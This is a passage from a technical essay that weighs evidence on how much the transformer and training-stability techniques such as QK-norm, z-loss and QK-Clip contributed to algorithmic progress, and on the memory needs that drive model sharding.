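| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

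On English to German, the base transformer scored higher than Google's single LSTM system with a seventh of the compute. On English to French, the base model scored lower than the LSTM system, but the large model beat it with a sixth of the compute. The large model also beat the LSTM ensemble with about a 48th of the compute, based on the score of 41.8 in the paper's table. The paper's text gives the score as 41.0, which would put the model just below both the LSTM ensemble and the convolutional ensemble.

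Vaswani and colleagues estimated these figures by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU, so a GPU that spends half its time waiting counts as if it were working throughout. The base transformer has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 updates on about 50,000 tokens each, which gives 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. This is an upper bound, because the rule assumes that every token passes through every parameter, and in a translation model each token passes through only part of the network. The true count was therefore at most about 60% of the published estimate. The paper does not give enough detail to correct the figures for the LSTM systems in the same way, so the compute-equivalent gain in its ratios cannot be separated from the throughput gain.

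Sanderson and colleagues used these training compute figures to estimate that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is between 20 and 50. The lower estimate comes from dividing 7.7 × 10¹⁹ by 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and the upper from dividing 1.2 × 10²¹ by 2.3 × 10¹⁹. They describe the lower one as an English–French comparison, but 7.7 × 10¹⁹ is the training compute of an English–German system. Both estimates compare the transformer with an ensemble of ConvS2S networks. Against a single ConvS2S network, the ratios fall to 2.9 and 6.5, which are probably too low because the transformer also scored higher. ConvS2S is convolutional, so the range of 20 to 50 is poor evidence about the transformer's gain over LSTMs.

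Another figure of about 60 comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 LSTM translation system with 61 times less compute. Ho and colleagues cite that result, and Gundlach and colleagues later credited it to Ho's group. The 61-fold saving also reflects three years of other improvements, including the attention mechanism that Google had already added to its LSTM system by 2016.

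### A statistical estimate

Ho and colleagues made their own estimate from published results on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. They fitted a scaling law in which the loss depends on parameters, training tokens and the year of publication, with an extra constant factor for transformers. In the best fit, this factor lowered the loss by 4.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

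They then calculated how many fewer parameters and tokens a transformer needs to reach the same loss as the other models. Across 100 refits on resampled data, the median was 7.2 times less compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Loss falls so slowly with compute in this fit that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A 4.6% reduction in loss is equivalent to 7.2 times the compute if the scaling exponent is about 0.024. At that exponent, a 3% reduction is equivalent to about 3.6 times the compute and a 7% reduction to about 21 times.

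The 7.2 figure is for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 10²² FLOP it falls only to 6.6. This is weak evidence that the gain is constant, because the model gives both groups the same exponents, which limits how much the estimated gain can grow. Ho and colleagues also did not control for the length of the text, and they warn that better algorithms and larger runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They add that 7.2 could understate the transformer's importance if the architecture also offers "a convenient vehicle through which to productively channel compute". That would be an enabling contribution, which their method does not measure.

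### Direct comparisons on text and speech

Experiments that train both architectures under the same conditions avoid many of these problems. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with the same context length. Among models with equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later ones. This fits the idea that an LSTM's fixed-size state retains long passages poorly. The measured gap therefore depends on how long the test passages are. Kaplan and colleagues did not compare the two architectures by compute.

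Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, did so for speech. They trained networks at Amazon to predict the next stretch of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in homes. The LSTMs had layer normalization and, above the first layer, residual connections, so they were more modern than those of the early 2010s. Both architectures approached the same irreducible loss, but along different slopes:

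| Architecture | Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.167 | 63.5 times |
| Transformer | 0.197 | 33.7 times |

The transformer was worse than the LSTM at small sizes but overtook it as the models grew. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.4 each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

### The LSTM scaling experiment

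Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test on language. They trained families of LSTMs and transformers on C4, a web text dataset, using the same tokenizer and 128-token passages. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

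Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM based on a 2017 study in which Melis, Dyer and Blunsom carefully tuned LSTM language models. They also tried two layers, but that version did worse at every size and had a lower scaling exponent. They removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to discourage memorisation, because dropout raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5.

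They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. At each of 11 widths they tried eight learning rates in short runs, estimated the best one by fitting a parabola to the results, and then fitted a curve that gives the best rate for any model size. They kept the other settings fixed. The final runs took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

The scaling exponents come from subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With four parts of the transformer reverted to older versions, its exponent was still 0.089, so most of the difference comes from the architecture itself.

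The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was larger at lower losses. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77-fold.

This growth follows from the exponents, which make the gap proportional to the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28 under the formula for scale-dependent gains. The gap therefore grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In terms of the transformer's compute, the power is 0.39 and the factor is about 2.4.

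The two measured gaps are consistent with this. Reducing the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 lowers the reducible part from 3.4 to 2.5. On the fitted lines, that takes 98 times as much compute for the LSTM and 27 times as much for the transformer. The gap should therefore grow by a factor of about 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28.

### How far the fitted lines reach

The experiment used very small models. A loss of 4.4 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1%. By the 6 × N × D rule, the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the fitted line puts its total loss at about 4.8. Even the gap of 29 therefore seems to rely on extending the LSTM's line to nearly ten times that compute. The gap of 77 requires an LSTM run of at least a few times 10¹⁹ FLOP, hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment.

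The extrapolation to 2023 goes much further. Gundlach and colleagues take that year's compute as 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimate that an LSTM would need 352 times as much, about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to match a transformer trained with Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and text. That is some 46 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run in the experiment. Epoch AI called an earlier version of the extrapolation heroic for covering five orders of magnitude, though for the LSTM the distance is closer to eight. It also pointed out that the finding that the gap depends on scale might itself depend on scale.

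The small size of the LSTMs is another reason for doubt. The largest represents each token with 384 numbers and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table connecting the two holds 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer has only about 1.2 million. Most of the arithmetic therefore goes into turning the LSTM's state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. An exponent measured on these models may not hold for an LSTM large enough that the recurrent layer accounts for most of the computation.

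The settings could also have favoured either architecture. Passages of 128 tokens are short, which should help the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers on later tokens. But Gundlach and colleagues followed the 2017 recipe and stopped the LSTM's gradient after 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from the whole passage.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their extrapolation depends on the exponents by changing the difference between them by 25% in either direction. They report the effect on their total estimate of progress up to 2023, which is a factor of 3,360 and includes other innovations besides the transformer. There are two ways to make the change:

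| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Total gain, originally 3,360 |
|---|---|
| The loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 to 35,860 |
| The constant in front of the power law | 17 to 2.16 million |

The first row is the more sensible test, because keeping the constant fixed tilts the line around a compute of 1 FLOP, so it no longer passes through the measured losses. Even so, a 25% error in the difference between the exponents changes the total by a factor of about 7 to 11. The choice of irreducible loss affects the total much less.

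### Do architectures have different exponents?

Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little change in exponents across architectures. Neither directly contradicts their result. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks and found an exponent of 0.0656 for both, to within 1%. But both architectures are recurrent, and the exponent describes how loss falls with more text rather than with more compute.

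*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the transformer against the LSTM. Bansal and colleagues trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One model was a transformer, and another used a transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. A single data exponent fitted both. If the exponents are equal, the weaker architecture needs the same multiple of the data to match the stronger one at every loss. Half of the hybrid was still a transformer, though, and Bansal and colleagues said they did not know whether the finding would hold for very different architectures.

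There is theoretical support for equal data exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts that when the amount of text limits a model, the exponent is

α_D = γ/(2β),

where γ describes how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and β how quickly the correlation between distant tokens fades. Both are properties of the text. The prediction assumes that the model learns to use the context it has quickly enough, which an LSTM may not do for distant tokens.

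Two architectures can have the same data exponent but different compute exponents. Under the Chinchilla formula, the compute exponent α depends on the parameter exponent α_N and the data exponent α_D through 1/α = 1/α_N + 1/α_D. If the transformer and the LSTM both have a data exponent of 0.28, the compute exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply parameter exponents of about 0.14 for the transformer and 0.09 for the LSTM. The transformer would then learn from additional text at the same rate as the LSTM but gain more from additional parameters.

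Other experiments suggest that architecture can affect scaling. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared variants of the transformer and found that some performed decently but had difficulty scaling up, including Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The evidence favours a transformer gain over the LSTM that grows with compute, since both studies that compared complete LSTMs and transformers by compute found a steeper slope for the transformer. How fast the gain grows is much less certain. The speech result implies that it grows by a factor of 1.4 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, the text result implies a factor of 1.9, and neither experiment came near the scale of a modern language model.

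### What a FLOP comparison leaves out

A finite compute-equivalent gain suggests that a developer without the transformer could have bought the same result with more compute. The argument that this hides part of the transformer's contribution runs as follows:

1. To calculate a gain, researchers estimate how much compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer. For the gap of 352, this is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
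2. A developer can finish a run of that size in an acceptable time only by spreading it over many chips.
3. An LSTM trained in the usual way processes tokens in order, so for a given batch it can keep fewer chips busy than a transformer can.
4. Above some amount of compute, an LSTM therefore cannot be trained in an acceptable time, and the gain describes a run that nobody could have carried out.

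It follows that the transformer also raised the usable-compute ceiling, which a ratio of FLOP cannot show.

Researchers do calculate gains in this way, at least when they count operations. The training compute estimates in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) are a partial exception because they include time when GPUs are idle. Performing 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP also clearly requires many chips. At the speed the paper assumed for a K80, the 96 GPUs that trained Google's translation system would take about 540 years.

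The main uncertainty is how much compute an LSTM could use, which none of these studies measured. Processing tokens in order limits parallelism but does not prevent it. An LSTM with 100 billion parameters, working on 3,000 texts at once, would do about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in each step of the forward pass. That is enough work for many chips, if they can exchange the state quickly after every token. A very large LSTM might therefore use more compute than the runs of 2016 suggest.

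Those runs still give a rough idea of the ceiling at the time. Google's published LSTM system used about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to the lines Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an LSTM with that much compute matches a transformer with only about 10¹⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's estimate for Google's production system is much higher, at 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, but very uncertain. It corresponds to a transformer with about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

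The argument would hold even if the LSTM's exponent were not lower. If an LSTM always needed about 7 times as much compute as a transformer to match it, as in the estimate by Ho and colleagues, an LSTM with 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would match a transformer with about 10²¹. GPT-3 used more than 300 times the transformer's figure in 2020, so an LSTM would have needed about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it. No one could have trained an ordinary LSTM with that much compute unless faster chips and better software had raised the LSTM's ceiling by a factor of about 300 in the meantime.

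### Recurrent networks can now train in parallel

One reply is that the ceiling came from how researchers trained recurrent networks, and they have since found other ways. Danieli and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter recurrent networks in parallel, and these reached perplexities comparable to those of similarly sized transformers. A developer today could avoid the transformer and still spread the training over many chips.

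That makes the transformer's enabling contribution temporary, like those of normalization and residual connections. The contribution was still real, because these methods appeared years after developers had begun scaling up transformers. Danieli and colleagues also had to redesign the LSTM to reduce the compute needed to multiply its matrices, so their success does not show that the 2017 version could have scaled. But if a redesigned recurrent network can match a transformer of the same size, some of the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured in the LSTM experiment may come from the old LSTM recipe rather than from recurrence. Comparing the scaling exponents of these newer networks with a transformer's would help settle this.

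ByteNet and ConvS2S, two earlier convolutional networks, already processed all the tokens of a sentence at once during training, so developers did not need the transformer for that. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reports that the transformer reached a better translation score than a single ConvS2S network with roughly a third to a sixth of the compute, which makes it a multiplier at that scale. The transformer may also have been able to use more compute effectively than convolutional networks, whose layers need a longer path to connect distant tokens, but the translation results cannot show this.

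### What each kind of evidence supports

The comparisons by FLOP support the claim that the transformer was a multiplier. It needed several times less compute than an LSTM even in small language models, though Droppo and Elibol found the opposite for small speech models. The scaling experiments support the idea that the gain grows with compute, and a gain of tens of times is plausible at 2017 scale. The gains of hundreds of times for 2023 are extrapolations, and the sensitivity analysis shows that they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

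The evidence that the transformer was also an enabler is indirect. An LSTM has to process a sequence one step at a time, and later transformer runs were much larger than the largest LSTM runs. This supports the claim that the transformer made more compute usable than the recurrent networks developers knew how to train in 2017, which were then the standard choice for language. The case is weaker when the transformer is compared with every architecture available that year, because convolutional networks could also train in parallel and none of these studies scaled them far enough to find their limit.

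## What keeps a very large training run from diverging?

The transformer let developers spread a run over thousands of chips, but a long run can still go wrong partway through. In a loss spike, the loss jumps within a few updates and often comes back down by itself. If it does not, the run has diverged, and the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or abandon the run.

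Researchers have to choose how to distinguish a loss spike from divergence. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 above its lowest value for at least 600 updates. Four runs trained on text with added noise differed only in their random seed. Two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one trained smoothly. On clean text, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size in the study, so the noise caused the failures. Because the outcome also depended on the seed, one successful run is weak evidence that a recipe is stable.

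Many loss spikes do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes models trained on text and biological sequences, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data. Other spikes are more serious. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives examples of both in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its account of training six open language models. In the largest model, one spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single update, and training continued unaffected. Another raised it from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 updates, and the team went back to a checkpoint.

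### Steps that overshoot

Whether a step is too large depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose that the loss depends on one parameter x as λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step with learning rate η gives

x_new = (1 − ηλ) × x.

If ηλ is below 2, each step moves x closer to the minimum at zero. If it is above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5 and cuts the loss to a quarter. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and the loss by 2.25, so after ten steps the loss is over 3,000 times larger.

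In a real network the curvature changes as the parameters change, so overshooting can stop by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which curves most steeply where one parameter is large. In a run with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11. At a high enough learning rate, the run diverges instead. The paper lists as an open problem whether spikes in large training runs happen this way.

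*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarises research showing that the curvature of the loss often rises during training until the optimiser's steps are too large for it. The loss then spikes, the parameters move to a flatter region, and the curvature starts rising again.

Adam can produce oversized steps in another way. For each parameter it keeps a running average v of the gradient and a running average u of the squared gradient, and it moves the parameter by

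η × v / (√u + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √u keeps the steps about the same size whether the gradients are large or small. But with Adam's default settings u adjusts slowly, because each new gradient gets a weight of 0.001 in u and 0.1 in v. After a period of small gradients, u is small, and a sudden large gradient gives a step that is much too big.

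For example, suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1. The next step is 3.3 times the usual size, and if the gradient stays at 1, the steps grow to about 6.6 times by the twelfth update. If u gives each new gradient a weight of 0.05 instead, the steps never exceed 1.1 times the usual size. Wortsman and colleagues cite several studies in which making u adjust faster got rid of loss spikes.

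### Scores that grow without bound

Attention compares a query from one token with a key from another. The attention score is their dot product divided by the square root of their length, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. If the scores are 20 and 10, the first token gets 99.995%. A small change in the scores then moves the weights over 4,000 times less than it would at 2 and 1, so training has almost no gradient with which to correct the attention layer.

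Queries and keys both come from multiplying the input by learned parameters, so doubling those parameters quadruples the attention scores. Wortsman and colleagues think this is why the scores can grow uncontrollably. In their experiments, the growth came from larger queries and keys rather than from closer alignment between them. They credit Dehghani and colleagues with documenting the problem in a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer.

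High attention scores do not always make training diverge. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. The scores came from a few attention heads (the parallel units in each attention layer) that put nearly all their weight on one token.

The model's output scores for the next token can drift too. The model gives token i the probability e^(yᵢ)/Z, where yᵢ is the token's score and Z is the sum of e^(y) over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the scores from drifting together. In the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the scores became very negative and the loss diverged towards the end of training.

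### What each technique limits

| Technique | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Warm-up | Step size early in training |
| Gradient clipping | Length of the gradient before the optimiser uses it |
| Update clipping | Length of the step the optimiser has calculated |
| Query-key normalization | Size of the queries and keys, and so of the attention scores |
| QK-Clip | Attention scores, by shrinking the parameters that produce them |
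| Z-loss | Drift in the output scores |
| Scale-aware learning rates | Change in a layer's output per update as the layer gets wider |

Wortsman and colleagues cite evidence that warm-up works mainly because the parameters move to flatter regions while the steps are still small. The K2 Team warmed up its largest model over 4,500 updates.

Gradient clipping sets a maximum length for the gradient and scales down any gradient that exceeds it. It affects few updates in a healthy run. In the K2 Team's largest model, it affected about 1.5% of updates in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second.

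Query-key normalization, or QK-norm, rescales each query and key before taking their dot product. If a head uses 128 numbers per token and normalization gives them a typical size of one, the attention score cannot exceed √128, or about 11, before any learned rescaling.

Z-loss adds 0.0001 × (ln Z)² to the loss. If every output score drifts down by 100 from a point where Z is 1, the penalty is 1.0, which is large compared with the usual changes in loss. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the team behind PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, introduced the penalty, and it is now common in training recipes.

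Scale-aware learning rates keep a layer's outputs from changing too much at each step as the layer gets wider. Adam moves each parameter by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In a layer with n inputs, if all the parameter changes push an output the same way, their combined effect is n times that of a single change, so going from 256 inputs to 4,096 makes it 16 times larger. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, therefore divides the learning rate of these layers by their width. Greg Yang and colleagues, who developed the method, found in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) that the best learning rate before this division stays about the same as a model gets wider, so developers can find it with a small model.

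Initialization can also depend on scale. Takase and colleagues, cited in *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), found that spikes in models with 1.7 billion parameters coincided with large gradients in particular parameters. They proposed scaling the starting values of the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

### Reproducing the failures in small models

Developers cannot easily study these failures in the largest models, because each experiment would cost as much as a full training run. Wortsman and colleagues found that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. They trained transformers of up to 4.8 billion parameters on web text, normally for 100,000 updates of about 131,000 tokens each. They tried seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and defined learning-rate sensitivity as how much worse the final loss was, on average, than with the best rate. They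 capped the loss of failed runs at its starting value.

Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Z-loss stopped the output scores from diverging, and in the larger models so did weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. Developers had first used both QK-norm and z-loss as remedies at large scale.

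Longer warm-up reduced sensitivity to the learning rate, most clearly in the larger models, some of which were unstable at the highest learning rate without it. μP kept the best learning rate constant across model sizes, but it did not lower the loss or reduce sensitivity, and models trained with it still needed QK-norm at high learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues point out that sensitivity matters less in practice if the best learning rate does not change. Sensitivity rose with model size even with QK-norm, and it rose faster with depth than with width.

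They could also predict divergence. All their runs with attention scores above 10,000 after 2,000 updates had diverged. A curve fitted to the scores of smaller models predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one without QK-norm, and it diverged, with scores close to the predicted value. To test whether high scores were themselves harmful, they artificially raised the scores in a model with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse at scores of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention layers.

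A less familiar problem came from gradients, which got smaller as models grew. Adam divides each update by the recent magnitude of the gradient plus a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸. At the largest model size, the gradients were close to ε, so the division no longer compensated for their size and the steps became too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the model with 4.8 billion parameters, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the model diverge.

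The main limit of these experiments is that they cover slow divergence but not sudden spikes. Their normal runs also used only about 13 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for some recent models, so problems that build up over a very long run might not appear.

### What happened in the large runs

Early large runs relied on people watching the loss. When it spiked during the training of models such as OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022, engineers went back a few hundred updates, skipped the batch they blamed and resumed training, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*.

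Skipping the batch assumes that its text caused the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reports that the PaLM team tested this by running the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not come back. When the K2 Team trained its largest model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near update 199,555. The software resumed from update 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached update 199,538 spiked there or within four updates. When the team went back to update 196,000, the model got past this point without a spike. Spikes returned a little later, and the software resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before engineers went further back. The same stretch of training led to spikes from one state of the model but not from another, which fits the PaLM result.

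Marin, an open lab that publishes its training logs, had more trouble in 2025. It had trained an 8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm, and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had also been stable. It used the same recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model with the same dimensions as OLMo 2 32B, an earlier open model. The loss spiked more often than it had at 8 billion parameters, but it kept recovering for about 70,000 updates.

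Marin lowered its gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2, because the gradient's length was usually about 0.2 and the old threshold let it grow fivefold. Unusually large steps always came before the spikes, so Marin also clipped the steps and then skipped the largest ones, an idea it took from OLMo. These measures may have made the spikes milder but did not stop them, and after 80,000 updates the spikes became unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimiser's running averages gave a few thousand stable updates before the spikes returned, and switching to the Muon optimiser delayed them only briefly.

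Marin then added QK-norm, citing reports by the OLMo team and Google DeepMind that it protects large models against spikes. Marin kept the parameters from update 80,000 and gradually raised the learning rate again. The loss was higher at first but recovered after about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. The final model trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, 3.8 trillion of them after the change.

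In its earlier 8-billion-parameter run, the lab had also seen the loss start rising when the learning rate got low. The run's log, *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, traces this to the output layer, whose parameters had grown very large. Adding z-loss stopped the rise.

The Kimi Team at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained a much larger mixture-of-experts model, with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which process each token (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The team used Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each update so that the parameters change at a similar rate in every direction. They chose it because it reached a lower loss than AdamW with the same compute, but attention scores exploded more often with Muon. In a test run with 53 billion parameters, they quickly passed 1,000.

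The Kimi K2 team could not use QK-norm because its version of attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use, so it developed QK-Clip, which checks the largest score of each attention head after every update. If that score, S, exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key parameters by √(100/S) each. A score of 400 halves both, which brings the score back to 100. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest scores stayed at the limit until about 30% of the way through training and then fell on their own.

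QK-Clip needs care because it can shrink parameters faster than training restores them. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that this happened in another team's early experiments, where a set of attention-key parameters shared by several heads shrank almost to zero.

The table compares these runs, with compute estimated by the 6 × N × D rule. For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of parameters that process each token.

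| Run | Parameters, total | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B, without QK-norm | 32 billion | 2.7 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Spikes that became unavoidable |
| Marin 32B, after adding QK-norm | 32 billion | 3.8 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | No more spikes |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 375 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ | 376 spikes, 40 returns to an earlier checkpoint |
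| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No spikes |

Size alone does not explain these results. The K2 Team used one recipe for four models of 3.7 to 36 billion parameters and scaled the settings together. Relative to their final values, the losses of all four fell along nearly the same curve. The scaled settings made the loss predictable, but the runs were not equally stable. The team had to return to a checkpoint before the latest one 43 times with the 7-billion model, 13 times with the 32-billion model and only once with the smallest.

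How the learning rate changes during training may matter more. The team's previous model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), had most of its spikes in the first 40% of training, while its learning rate was still high. K2-Horizon's larger models stayed at the peak learning rate until the end of the main run, and their spikes continued throughout. Only the 0.9-billion-parameter model had a learning rate that fell gradually, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The team thinks the constant learning rate is probably why the larger models kept spiking, although the 0.9-billion-parameter model also differed in size and data.

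### Saving restarts or raising the ceiling

A technique that only prevents spikes from which a run would have recovered is an efficiency multiplier, because it saves compute that developers would otherwise throw away. In its largest run, for example, the K2 Team returned to earlier checkpoints 29 times in the first phase of training and 11 times in the second. Each return discarded at most 4,217 updates in the first phase and 3,761 in the second. Even if every return had discarded that many, the total would have been about 164,000 updates, or 36% of the 450,000 that led to the final model. Restarts from the latest checkpoint wasted up to 250 more updates each. Preventing the spikes would therefore have multiplied the run's efficiency by perhaps 1.4 or less, not counting idle chips and engineers' time.

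Some techniques that help prevent divergence also lower the loss directly. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* limits how far an update can move the parameters in any one direction, and reports better validation loss with several optimisers. This makes compute go further even for a developer whose runs never diverge.

Marin's run is the best evidence that a stability technique can make more compute usable. Its model trained without QK-norm for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Chinchilla's total, and then stopped improving. Restarting from the same checkpoint with other remedies failed, so more compute alone would not have helped. Adding QK-norm let the model use another 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

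But that ceiling was specific to Marin's recipe. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, and that it may be unnecessary with the right settings. The fixes Marin describes do not include training the 32-billion model with a lower learning rate. Experiments by Wortsman and colleagues suggest that this could have worked, because their models without QK-norm diverged only above a certain learning rate. That threshold falls as models grow, so a developer without QK-norm would have to train larger models at lower learning rates and use more compute to reach the same loss. QK-norm would then not be strictly required, but it would save compute by an amount that depends on model size. No one has measured how large that saving would be at the size of current models.

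QK-Clip has a narrower role, which is to let developers keep Muon's efficiency in larger models. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters and similar attention, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without returning to an earlier checkpoint, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*. Its developers used AdamW, and the Kimi Team saw fewer exploding scores with AdamW than with Muon. A developer could therefore train a model of roughly this size without QK-Clip by giving up Muon. When a developer uses both, the saving is due to Muon and QK-Clip together.

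Even that depends on the rest of the training setup. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a stress test at twice the best learning rate. The two runs with Muon had far fewer spikes than the one with AdamW, and one of them had none, although their gradients were typically larger and their largest activations higher. The architecture also differed, so the test does not isolate the effect of the optimiser, but it does show that large gradients and activations are imperfect warning signs. In the K2 Team's largest run, too, the size of the gradient was little help in predicting a spike until the last ten updates before it, when the spike may already have begun.

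For the largest open model of 2026, the evidence comes mainly from its developer. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which process each token. Kimi credits stable training at this size to several changes, including a new way to balance work across the model's 896 experts, a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately, and an activation function that keeps values under control. Kimi also claims that K3's architecture, training recipe and data together make scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, but that figure measures efficiency rather than stability. Showing that the stability measures were necessary would require training a model of this size without them, and the announcement reports no such run.

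## Do memory sharding and model parallelism count as algorithmic progress?

Developers train models too large for one chip by splitting the parameters, or the values stored with them, across many chips. These methods don't change the result of training and save no FLOP, so their compute-equivalent gain is 1. But on 2019 chips, developers could not train language models much larger than a billion parameters if every chip held a full copy of the model. Splitting the model is therefore one of the clearest enabling contributions, though whether it counts as algorithmic progress depends on what researchers measure.

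### What has to fit in memory

In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the memory that Adam needs for each parameter. Chips multiply 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, so the parameter and its gradient are stored in 16 bits, or two bytes each. Adam's updates need more precision, so it also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two 32-bit running averages, at four bytes each. The total is 16 bytes, eight times the size of the 16-bit parameter.

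GPT-3's 175 billion parameters therefore take 2.8 terabytes. That fills 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the most on any Nvidia GPU in 2021, or 88 of the earlier 32-gigabyte V100s.

The forward pass then adds its intermediate results, or activations, which the chips keep until the backward pass needs them. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, calculated that one passage of text takes

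s × h × (34 + 5 × a × s/h) bytes per layer,

where s is the number of tokens, h is how many numbers represent each token and a is the number of attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 96 heads, represents each token with 12,288 numbers and processes 2,048 tokens at once. One passage therefore takes 2.9 gigabytes per layer and about 275 gigabytes in all, more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

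Plain data parallelism does not allow larger models to fit in memory, because every chip holds a full copy of the model. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that it ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on 32-gigabyte chips.

### Three ways to split the load

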